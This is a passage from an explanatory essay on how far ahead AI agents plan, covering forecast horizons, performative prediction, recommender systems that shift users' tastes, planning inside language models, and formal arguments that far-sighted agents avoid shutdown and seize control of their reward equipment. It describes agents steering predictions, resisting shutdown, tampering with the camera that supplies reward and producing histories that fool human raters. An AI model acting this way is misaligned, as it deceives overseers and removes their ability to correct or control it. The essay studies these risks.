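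*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) studies programs that decide when to charge and discharge a battery. As the forecast gets longer, the program's profit rises and then levels off. The paper identifies the length at which profit stops rising and describes any longer forecast as redundant. Tomorrow's electricity prices affect whether to charge tonight, but next month's matter little because the battery will have filled and emptied many times by then.

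*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a related quantity, the effective planning window, as the smallest number of steps W such that an agent can act as well as possible by maximising reward over the next W steps and ignoring later reward. In a task with a short window, far-sighted and short-sighted objectives can favour the same behaviour. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of a task's rewards and of the transitions between its situations that limit how much an agent loses by planning too few steps ahead with an accurate model.

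Choosing a modest goal does not by itself create such a ceiling, even if it caps the reward. Suppose the designers give the robot 1 point if the flat is clean at noon and nothing otherwise. The robot can earn at most 1 point, but its expected return is the probability that the flat is clean at noon, and a better plan can usually raise that probability a little. The robot could clean twice, check the dust sensor again, or keep the cat out of the room. To create a ceiling, the designers would have to give equal scores to all plans with a success probability above, say, 99 per cent.

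This problem came up in comments on the essay *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. One commenter wrote that nobody knows how to tell a superintelligent system to do a task and then stop. Another answered that existing AI looked like the opposite case, because engineers seemed able to build only systems that do one well-defined thing, with a fixed amount of processing time and no memory between uses. The first commenter thought this was because the systems were not yet general enough. The two were partly discussing different things, since a time limit imposed from outside doesn't give the objective itself a stopping point. Developers now also train models on tasks with hundreds of steps, and these models fit the second commenter's description less well.

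### The cost of looking ahead

Planning further ahead takes longer because there are more possible futures to search. If the robot can choose among four actions at each step, there are about a thousand sequences of five actions and more than a million sequences of ten. Practical planners examine only a sample of them, but still need more time for longer plans. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compares planners that use a learned model of their environment. With a ten-step look-ahead, an existing method called LeWM took 1.2 seconds on average to plan, and its planning time rose steeply with longer look-aheads. A new version that predicts stretches of the future in parallel took 0.37 seconds.

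Computing time doesn't always reduce the return. A cleaning robot that has to act in real time misses dust while it plans, so its objective already favours a shorter search when the extra search isn't worth the delay. If the environment waits for the agent's next move, planning time doesn't reduce the return unless the designers subtract something for it. When engineers make planning reduce the return less, as in this case, the length of search that gives the highest return grows.

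### Errors in the agent's model

Mistakes in an agent's learned model of the world accumulate as it forecasts further ahead. Suppose each step of a forecast has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and one wrong step makes the rest of the plan worthless. A reward 100 steps away then has a 37 per cent chance of arriving, so the errors add the same discount as setting γ to 0.99 would. If the agent makes only a tenth as many errors, it can plan about ten times as far ahead with the same reliability.

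Because of these errors, an agent can earn more long-run reward by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 small random environments with ten situations and two actions each. An agent built a model from between 5 and 50 short samples of random behaviour, then computed the best policy for that model using various values of γ. The researchers scored every policy by its return at γ = 0.99. The planning γ that gave the highest score was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the agent got more data.

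The explanation is *overfitting*, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. At γ = 0, if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be best, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on how the environment works. In an environment of the size Jiang and colleagues used, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates. With so many candidates and so little data, the agent is likely to pick one that looks good only in its faulty model.

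Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss from planning with a discount factor γ when the task's true discount factor is γ*. With high probability, the loss is at most

(γ* − γ)Rmax / ((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax / (1−γ)²) × √(L / 2n)

Here n is the number of observations of each action in each situation, and L is a logarithm that grows with the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. If γ* is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, this loss is 90 points out of a possible 100, so planning with a short horizon can lose most of the possible reward in the worst case. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It rises steeply with γ but halves when the agent has four times as much data. The total can exceed the largest possible loss, so the formula predicts actual losses poorly, but it explains why the best γ lies in the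 middle and why more data raises it.

The same pattern appeared when the agent had a perfect model but could only sample possible futures from it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a puzzle in which a rover looks for valuable rocks over hundreds of steps. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the agent sampled more futures before each move, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

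More recent planners show similar limits. In *HaM-World* (2026), researchers changed only how far ahead a trained system looked, which was normally six steps. The best look-ahead was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the system performed better than at six only when balancing a pole on a cart. On the other three tasks, performance fell by 8.8 to 85.8 per cent, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents built on language models, every model gave fewer correct answers when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only one. The models included GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, which newer models have since replaced.

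Reducing the error per step doesn't always help either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model on a navigation task. The version that predicted the next step most accurately was the worst of the three for long-range planning. A sharper model may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much of the past they used, and three versions are too few to separate these explanations.

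These results limit how far ahead an agent benefits from planning, but the objective still covers a long horizon. Jiang and colleagues scored every policy at γ = 0.99, and short-sighted planning won because it earned more reward over that long horizon. Better data, more search and better models therefore all raise the return, and each makes longer planning more useful. An agent can also avoid some of the errors by replanning from a real observation after each step, as the planner in *HaM-World* does.

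### Does an unpredictable world make long-range planning useless?

More data reduces the errors that come from having too little of it, but some uncertainty may never shrink. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. Large systems with many people behave chaotically, so tiny differences now grow into large ones later. A clever forecaster can beat a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin over a short period, but the margin shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until even the best forecaster does no better than the rule.

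Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. Computer models that do enormous calculations are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. For later dates, the seasonal average is about as good. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to spend their effort on questions of medium difficulty, because a simple rule is enough for very predictable questions and no amount of effort helps with very unpredictable ones. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge when it is done, such as designing a bridge, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They call their claims more likely true than false, and they don't say that an AI capable of long-range planning is impossible.

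Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the army entrance tests of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to long-range decisions, top executives would come from the highest 0.1 per cent. But comparing executives with each other supports the opposite conclusion. Those in companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the average, those in companies with 25 to 249 scored about 0.6 above it, and pay rose with the scores. The figures also describe who gets these jobs, not how much better a company would do with a more able planner. A commenter on the Alignment Forum added that comparisons among humans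 cannot show what a mind beyond the human range might achieve.

Another commenter there agreed that the future becomes less predictable but argued that the skill needed to make the best possible forecast probably keeps rising with distance, since even chaotic systems have patterns that are hard to find. On this view, the benefit of extra intelligence peaks at middle distances, because two forecasters of different ability both do well on easy, short-range questions and both do badly on very distant ones. Barak and Edelman's own view is close to this, so the dispute is about where the peak lies. An AI would have little advantage in planning a company's next decade if the peak is at a few weeks, but its advantage could be decisive if the peak is at several years.

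The average value of long-range planning may also be the wrong measure. A reader of Barak's blog objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such strategy exists. An agent with a distant goal can also choose plans that depend little on prediction. A robot benefits from a full battery even if it doesn't know where dust will fall next week, and the same may be true of money or control over the reward. Another Alignment Forum commenter argued that if elaborate long-range schemes bring no advantage, an agent with a long-range goal will still pursue it, using simple, quick steps in areas where it does have an advantage, such as engineering.

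Barak and Edelman's distinction between kinds of work is also not entirely clear. They describe scientists as having short-term goals because a paper can be judged on its own merits. As a counterexample, another reader of the blog pointed to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone could tell whether the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned that outline into a proof.

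Barak and Edelman claim that the best long-range plan may be only slightly better than one a person could make, though nobody has measured whether that is true for plans that take years. Their objection is strongest against the idea that a far-sighted agent must be able to outplan people however far ahead it plans. It gives no reason to think that the objective would stop ranking better plans higher.

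### What "arbitrarily competent" can mean

Suppose an agent could choose from an endless series of plans with expected returns of 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 100. Every plan is better than the one before, so the objective always favours a later plan. But no plan reaches 100, and choosing any plan after the tenth adds less than 0.1 points to the tenth plan's return.

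However competent a plan is, a far-sighted objective ranks a more competent one higher, if one exists. In this sense, it favours arbitrarily competent plans. But if the discount factor γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds Rmax, no plan can earn more than Rmax/(1−γ). Model errors, computing time and an unpredictable world may keep the best plan an agent can find far below this limit.

Small gains in expected return can come with large changes in behaviour. In the interview, Cohen and his hosts discuss an agent that builds a defence against comets to make its reward slightly more certain. Building it would raise the agent's expected return by less than one part in a million, but could make an enormous difference to everyone else.

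## How does a short-sighted classifier differ?

An image classifier has a best possible score, and no plan about the world can improve on it. Suppose engineers want the robot vacuum cleaner to recognise the cat. They take 100,000 photographs at floor height and label each one "cat" or "no cat". Training repeats a cycle in which the program draws a photograph at random and a neural network turns its pixels into a probability that the picture shows a cat. A formula called the *loss* compares this probability with the label and returns a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If the network answers "90 per cent cat", the penalty is 0.11 when the label is "cat" and 2.30 when it is "no cat". The program calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers, its *weights*, affected the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in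 the direction that lowers it.

The network's answer has no influence on which photograph comes next. If the network mistakes the cat for a cushion, its weights change, but the cat doesn't run away and the rug doesn't get any dirtier. The formula for the expected loss, the average penalty over many photographs, has the same property:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], for pairs (x, y) from D

Here x is a photograph, y its label, θ the weights, f(x; θ) the network's answer, ℓ the loss, and D the distribution that the photographs and labels come from. The weights affect the answers but not D. In a reinforcement learner's expected return, the policy affects both the actions and the distribution of situations and rewards, because the actions help determine which situations and rewards come later.

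The lowest possible expected loss therefore depends only on D. Some photographs are too dark or blurred for anyone to be sure whether they show the cat. If nine out of ten pictures with a certain dark shape under the sofa show it, the best answer is a 90 per cent chance of a cat, and the average loss on those pictures is 0.33. Statisticians call this loss *irreducible error*. A larger network or a ten-year plan can't reduce it, whereas a robot that earns a point per gram of dust gains from a better plan whenever one exists.

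The classifier's answers cannot alter the file of labels to lower its recorded loss, because the training program uses each answer only to calculate a penalty and adjust the weights.

### Supervised learning as one-step reinforcement learning

A host of Hear This Idea asked Cohen how a reward differs from being told that a guess was correct. Cohen replied that one could call supervised learning an example of "very myopic" reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a reward for a correct prediction and nothing otherwise. The photograph is then the observation, the label is the action, and γ is 0.

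The comparison is accurate for scoring, because both learners gain only from their current answer. But after a mistake, the classifier still gets the correct label, while a reinforcement learner would learn only that its answer earned nothing.

The comparison also obscures why the classifier is short-sighted. Raising γ from 0 to 0.999 can reverse a robot's choice between nearby crumbs and a distant rug, but it wouldn't change the classifier's best answer to any photograph, because that answer doesn't affect the later photographs or the rewards available on them. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence later data is absent when each example is independent of earlier answers. The actions of a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 still change the world it acts in, so the incentive is present and the designers have to rely on the learning algorithm to keep it hidden.

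When a host compared one-step learning to teaching a dog a trick, Cohen said that a real dog probably plans further ahead, because it has to be in the same room as its owner to get the treat and so may go there first. The classifier can't prepare for a reward in this way, because it can't bring about an easier photograph.

Once the engineers install the classifier in the robot, its answers affect which pictures it sees next. If it answers "cat", the robot turns away and the camera photographs a wall. But the classifier's weights are fixed and there is no loss or further training, so nothing favours answers that lead to easy pictures. If the engineers later retrain the classifier on photographs from the robot's camera, its past answers will have shaped its new training data.

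### A recommendation that changes the user

A recommender system can be a short-sighted classifier or a far-sighted reinforcement learner. Suppose a video site can show a new user one of two recommendations. Recommendation A has a 0.5 chance of a click in every round. Recommendation B has a 0.4 chance in the first round, but it also shifts the user's taste, so if the site keeps showing B, the chance is 0.7 in every later round.

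| Rounds counted | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 69.7 |

A system should show A if it counts one round and B if it counts ten. If the rounds never end and each is discounted by a factor of γ relative to the one before, B is better whenever γ is above one third, which is an effective horizon of only 1.5 steps. So a system can gain from changing its users without being very far-sighted.

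A one-round classifier trained on past clicks could predict all three probabilities as accurately as the ten-round system, including the rise to 0.7 after B. If the site always shows the item with the highest predicted chance of an immediate click, a new user will still get A. The ten-round system shows B because its objective includes the later clicks that result from the change in taste.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) frames recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the user together with their history on the site, the action is the recommended item, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition includes the recommendation's effect on the user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training over a long horizon gives such systems a direct incentive to make users' preferences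 easier to satisfy. It proposes learning from past interactions how preferences change, estimating how a new recommender would change them before anyone uses it, and penalising changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. That range could be based on how users' tastes would have developed without the system. The method worked in simulations, where the researchers could check the estimated preferences against the true ones.

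### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect its own data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that the applicant is likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

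Perdomo and colleagues change one term in the expected loss. The data now come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for data z from D(θ)

They call this quantity the *performative risk*. As in reinforcement learning, a model can lower this risk in two ways, by predicting the data more accurately or by making the data easier to predict. A later review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), calls these learning and steering.

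A simplified version of an example from the 2020 paper shows how they differ. A coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 2 points. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result.

| Method | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
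| Fit the forecast once, to flips made under a 50% forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrain until the forecast stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimise the performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecast with the lowest error misstates the coin's probability by almost 7 points. Its error is lowest because it pushes the coin further from an even chance, which makes the coin easier to predict. The retrained forecast exactly matches the probability it produces, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

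Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. The first round gives 70 per cent, the next 74, then 74.8, and the forecast settles at 75. In each round, the training program treats the latest data as fixed and fits them, so it never compares the data that different forecasts would produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data also converge to stability.

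*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods for finding a stable model, such as retraining, converge to the one with the highest, and therefore worst, performative risk. Performative risk contains an incentive to steer, but ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for it, because the objective in each round rewards only a better fit to data that already exist.

A system that did minimise performative risk would have an incentive to influence the world even with a short horizon, because its prediction and the resulting effect fall within a single step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies this to AI systems that forecast events. Even a system that optimises only the accuracy of its current forecast has an incentive to pick one that makes itself very likely to come true. For example, a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could make customers withdraw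 their money and so cause the failure. The customers would lose their savings, although the system would gain only an accurate forecast. Its incentive is therefore narrower than that of an agent that collects reward for years.

Choosing a better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Forecasters often use *strictly proper* scoring rules, under which an honest probability gives the best expected score. Squared error is strictly proper, yet it favoured the exaggerated forecast of the coin. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that such rules generally don't guarantee honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. Some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth when a question has two possible outcomes, but no rule can guarantee that with three or more.

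A predictor might also come to steer outcomes even if its engineers only fitted it to past data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways this could happen. The predictor could search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, which would make it a single-step planner. It could learn from historical data to aim for accuracy in general, then face a situation in which it can detect that its forecast affects the outcome. Companies could also keep the predictors that score best in deployment, and so select those that steer. Checking forecasts against outcomes might not expose the steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape its data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes.

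### Selecting among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection on supervised learners as well as on the prisoner's dilemma players with a γ of 0. In each round, their supervised learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Within a single round, the best guess for each number is 0. But whenever the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes all of the next round's error on the first number. If that number normally has a variance of 1, the reduction is about four times the increase.

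Ordinary training adjusts the guesses only to reduce the present error, and it almost never led to guesses above 0.5. When the researchers added population-based training, the same outer loop of selection as in the prisoner's dilemma, large populations often guessed above 0.5 despite the higher present error, even though each learner's loss function had not changed.

The effect also appeared when selection took place after every round, so comparing learners over many rounds can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the effect comes partly from a correlation between a learner's choices in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which makes its present reward higher, so selection favours it.

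The researchers checked this with Q-learning. With γ at 0 and no selection, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. In this game, defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the same situation. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimate of cooperation's value therefore includes a benefit that came from the previous action. This failure occurred only when they started the agent after a round of cooperation and gave it one artificial memory of a poor reward for defecting. Without this start, every agent learned to defect.

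Their simulated news site is closer to a real application. It has ten types of reader and ten types of article, and a small network learns by supervised training to predict which article a reader will click. Showing an article at the top of the page raises that reader's interest in its topic, and readers more interested in the top article become more likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and in one version they selected learners by accuracy every ten steps. Selection raised accuracy sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the site.

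Selection increased the drift only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Less accurate learners caused less drift with selection than without it, perhaps because they couldn't yet make use of the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how much a real news site changes its readers. But it does show that a training process can reward influence on readers even when the loss function covers only the next click, because the selection step favoured that influence whenever it raised accuracy. A company that runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks makes a similar selection, even if each recommender is a simple classifier.

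### Looking ahead within a text

A language model in its first stage of training is also a classifier. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen described GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as supervised learners whose input is all the text so far and whose label is the next word. More exactly, the label is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If a sentence continues "the cat sat on the mat" and the model predicted "sofa", the model receives a penalty and then predicts what comes after "mat". Because the text is fixed, a different guess wouldn't make the rest easier to predict, so the training data are as independent of the model's answers as the photographs are.

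Such models nevertheless compute information that helps predict tokens beyond the next one. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that compute a set of internal numbers at each token and can reuse them at every later one. Training reduces the total loss over all the tokens in a passage, so it adjusts the computation at the tenth token partly to reduce the loss at the twentieth.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations for this preparation. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. To tell the two apart, they trained some models *myopically*, preventing the loss at later tokens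 from adjusting the computation at earlier ones.

Pre-caching was essential in an artificial task where the model sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of ten earlier numbers and add up the results. An ordinary model learned to compute the function as each number arrived and store the result. When 30 per cent of positions required a sum, its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

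With real text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the correct token roughly 13 per cent more probability. A model that couldn't use its earlier computations at all had a loss of 5.33. Breadcrumbs were therefore enough to provide most of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although they started from models that had already had ordinary training.

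Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap on simple children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones. They used different models and texts, and their myopic training was also stricter. It stopped later losses from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier computations for reading, an adjustment Wu and colleagues had allowed. The myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well as the ordinary ones.

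Rofin and colleagues identified a third source of apparently useless computation. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a calculation that helps at one point in a text may also be carried out where it has no use. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the internal features that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead tended to have relatively little pre-caching. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. One can therefore predict a later word from a model's internal numbers even if the model hasn't prepared for it.

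The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

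Changing the features changed the whole line, which is much stronger evidence of planning than reading off a future word. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method, which replaces parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied, Haiku, is also a finished product, and developers usually train such models further after the next-token stage, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the planning.

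In later work on openly available models, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters improvised on the same poetry task, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Further training to follow instructions refined planning the model already had, which suggests that next-token prediction can produce some planning by itself.

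*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a larger Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters, has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, where no rhyme has to follow. A similar feature in Llama 3.1, a Meta model of nearly the same size, isn't active at either break. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the line break in three model families, and more clearly in larger models. Only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 used that information when writing the line.

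Size may explain part of the disagreement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a recognisable mechanism for rhyming in larger models, but these models begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme near its end. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the poetry experiment on smaller open models and found no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break in 8,640 generated lines. Changes made at the line break strongly affected the next token, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The paper leaves open whether the models are too small, the method misses their plans, or they improvise.

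How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on text generated from formal grammars and on finding paths through a network of points. The computation before each answer mostly contained information about the next few tokens in the grammar task. It contained much more about later tokens in the path-finding task, where an early wrong turn can make the goal unreachable.

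In these cases, next-token training rewards preparation only because it improves the prediction of a text that already exists. It does not reward the model for changing what a reader does. When the same model writes a poem, however, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a feature for "rabbit" at the line break does determine what follows. Next-token training never scores these choices by their results. If developers then reward the model for finished poems or completed tasks, they can build on its ability to work towards a later word, which it learned while it was still trained as a classifier.

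## Why might the best long-range plans include taking control?

A far-sighted objective favours more competent plans, whatever those plans contain. Researchers in two lines of formal work conclude that the most competent plans often involve keeping or taking control that people would rather hold themselves. Alexander Turner and colleagues count the options that each action leaves open. Michael Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that reward reaches an agent through equipment such as cameras and wires, which the agent may learn to control.

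### Keeping options open

In 2019 Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent can have a reason to stay switched on without that instinct. The paper defines *power* as the ability to achieve goals in general. A switched-off robot has none, because it can no longer influence what happens.

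To measure power, they consider a task with a finite number of *states*, where a state is the full situation of the agent and its surroundings. They give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, work out the highest return an agent could earn from a given starting state, and average this over all the possible draws. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ) / γ) × (V(s, γ) − m)

Here V(s, γ) is the average best return from s, and m is the average reward of a single state. Subtracting m removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

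Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner stands in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters a cupboard and the door locks forever. If it goes right, it reaches a hall, and on the next step it has to enter the kitchen, the bedroom or the living room, where the door also locks forever. Each place gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The cupboard has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three.

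Let L be the cupboard's reward, H the hall's, and M the reward of the best room. Multiplied by 1−γ, the return is L for going left and (1−γ)H + γM for going right. Since L is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that right is better equals the average value of the second expression:

(1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

When γ is close to 0, the robot in effect compares only the cupboard with the hall, so going right is best for half of all reward functions. At γ = 0.9, going right is best for 72.5 per cent. As γ approaches 1, the share approaches three quarters, because the robot should end up in whichever of the four permanent places has the highest reward, and three of them are on the right. If it could also stay in the hall forever, the share would approach four fifths.

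Distant options also matter more to a far-sighted agent. If the robot must take ten steps through a passage with no choices before it reaches the hall, its power at the start of the passage is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at γ = 0.99.

### The theorem and the off switch

Turner and colleagues prove the general result under strict conditions. The task has finitely many states, and each action has only one possible outcome. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution, and every path worth taking ends in a permanent state, where the agent stays. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions whose best policy ends in a given group of permanent states equals that group's share of all the permanent states the agent can reach.

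The main example is a small navigation task from a standard AI textbook, with 11 states in which the agent can stay. If one of these states represents being shut down, the best far-sighted policy avoids it for 10 out of 11 reward functions. The fraction is the same if shutdown happens automatically unless the agent prevents it, however complicated preventing it is. This holds only if γ is extremely close to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.00003, so an agent would give up almost no immediate reward for a precaution that took that long to pay off.

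In the same task, the best policy avoids staying in any given state, including shutdown, for 10 out of 11 reward functions. Shutdown matters more than the other states because people can impose it before the agent reaches the state it prefers.

The result also isn't true by definition. A later version of the paper includes a task in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is best for only a third of reward functions.

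### Random rewards and imperfect agents

Engineers don't draw reward functions at random. If they reward the robot only for sitting in the cupboard, it should go left at any γ above 0. The later version of the paper therefore replaces the random draws with rearrangements of a single reward function. Suppose the cupboard and the three rooms give rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and the cupboard gets the highest in only 6, so a sufficiently far-sighted robot should go right in the other 18. This removes the assumption about the distribution, but engineers don't choose among rearrangements at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

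The fractions also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot can park in the cupboard facing any of three walls, and the modeller counts these as three permanent states with separate rewards. The cupboard then has as many permanent states as the rooms, and going right is best for only half of reward functions, although the flat hasn't changed. A figure such as 10 out of 11 is therefore a property of the model, not the probability that a real system resists shutdown.

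Another objection is that the theorem covers only optimal policies, whereas trained policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that the tendency extends to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others. Changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect any of these procedures towards different outcomes.

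The corridor example shows why the argument barely depends on optimality. Even a robot that always sought the permanent place with the lowest reward would go right in three quarters of cases, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be in any of the places. But the robot's choice must depend on the rewards. The argument doesn't apply to a network that has learned to turn left at every junction, because it goes left wherever the rewards are.

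An agent also can't use options it doesn't know about. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead a person to pick the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the person has the power to win. They describe a task where one route offers more permanent states, but two of these can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost never find those actions, so the other route gives it more usable power.

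There is less support for the claim that keeping options open leads to conflict with people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from someone else. Their theorems describe a single agent in its environment.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more specific reason why an agent might come into conflict with people. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Engineers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The magic box removes the problem of deciding what to reward, so anything that goes wrong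 has another cause.

Because the agent acts in the real world, it has to learn what its reward depends on. One explanation is that the reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model, because the box is further from the agent than the camera is. In the *proximal* model, the reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, both models fit the past data equally well.

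The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which rules out the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box. From then on, the plan with the highest expected return is the one that best controls what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters only where it affects the camera's view.

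A host of the Hear This Idea podcast asked Cohen whether engineers could stage such events in training and tell the agent that those rewards were false. Cohen replied that the engineers would need some signal, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which would also fit the new data. Each such exception makes the proximal model more complicated, and he would like researchers to study whether enough of them could lead an agent to dismiss it.

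Other kinds of feedback have the same weakness. Suppose people also score imagined histories, which are sequences of actions and observations, by how good the world would be afterward. An action in one of these histories might secretly start a harmful program while every observation looks normal. The person scoring that history would not notice the program and would score the history highly, so the agent would learn to produce histories that look good to people.

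### Six assumptions

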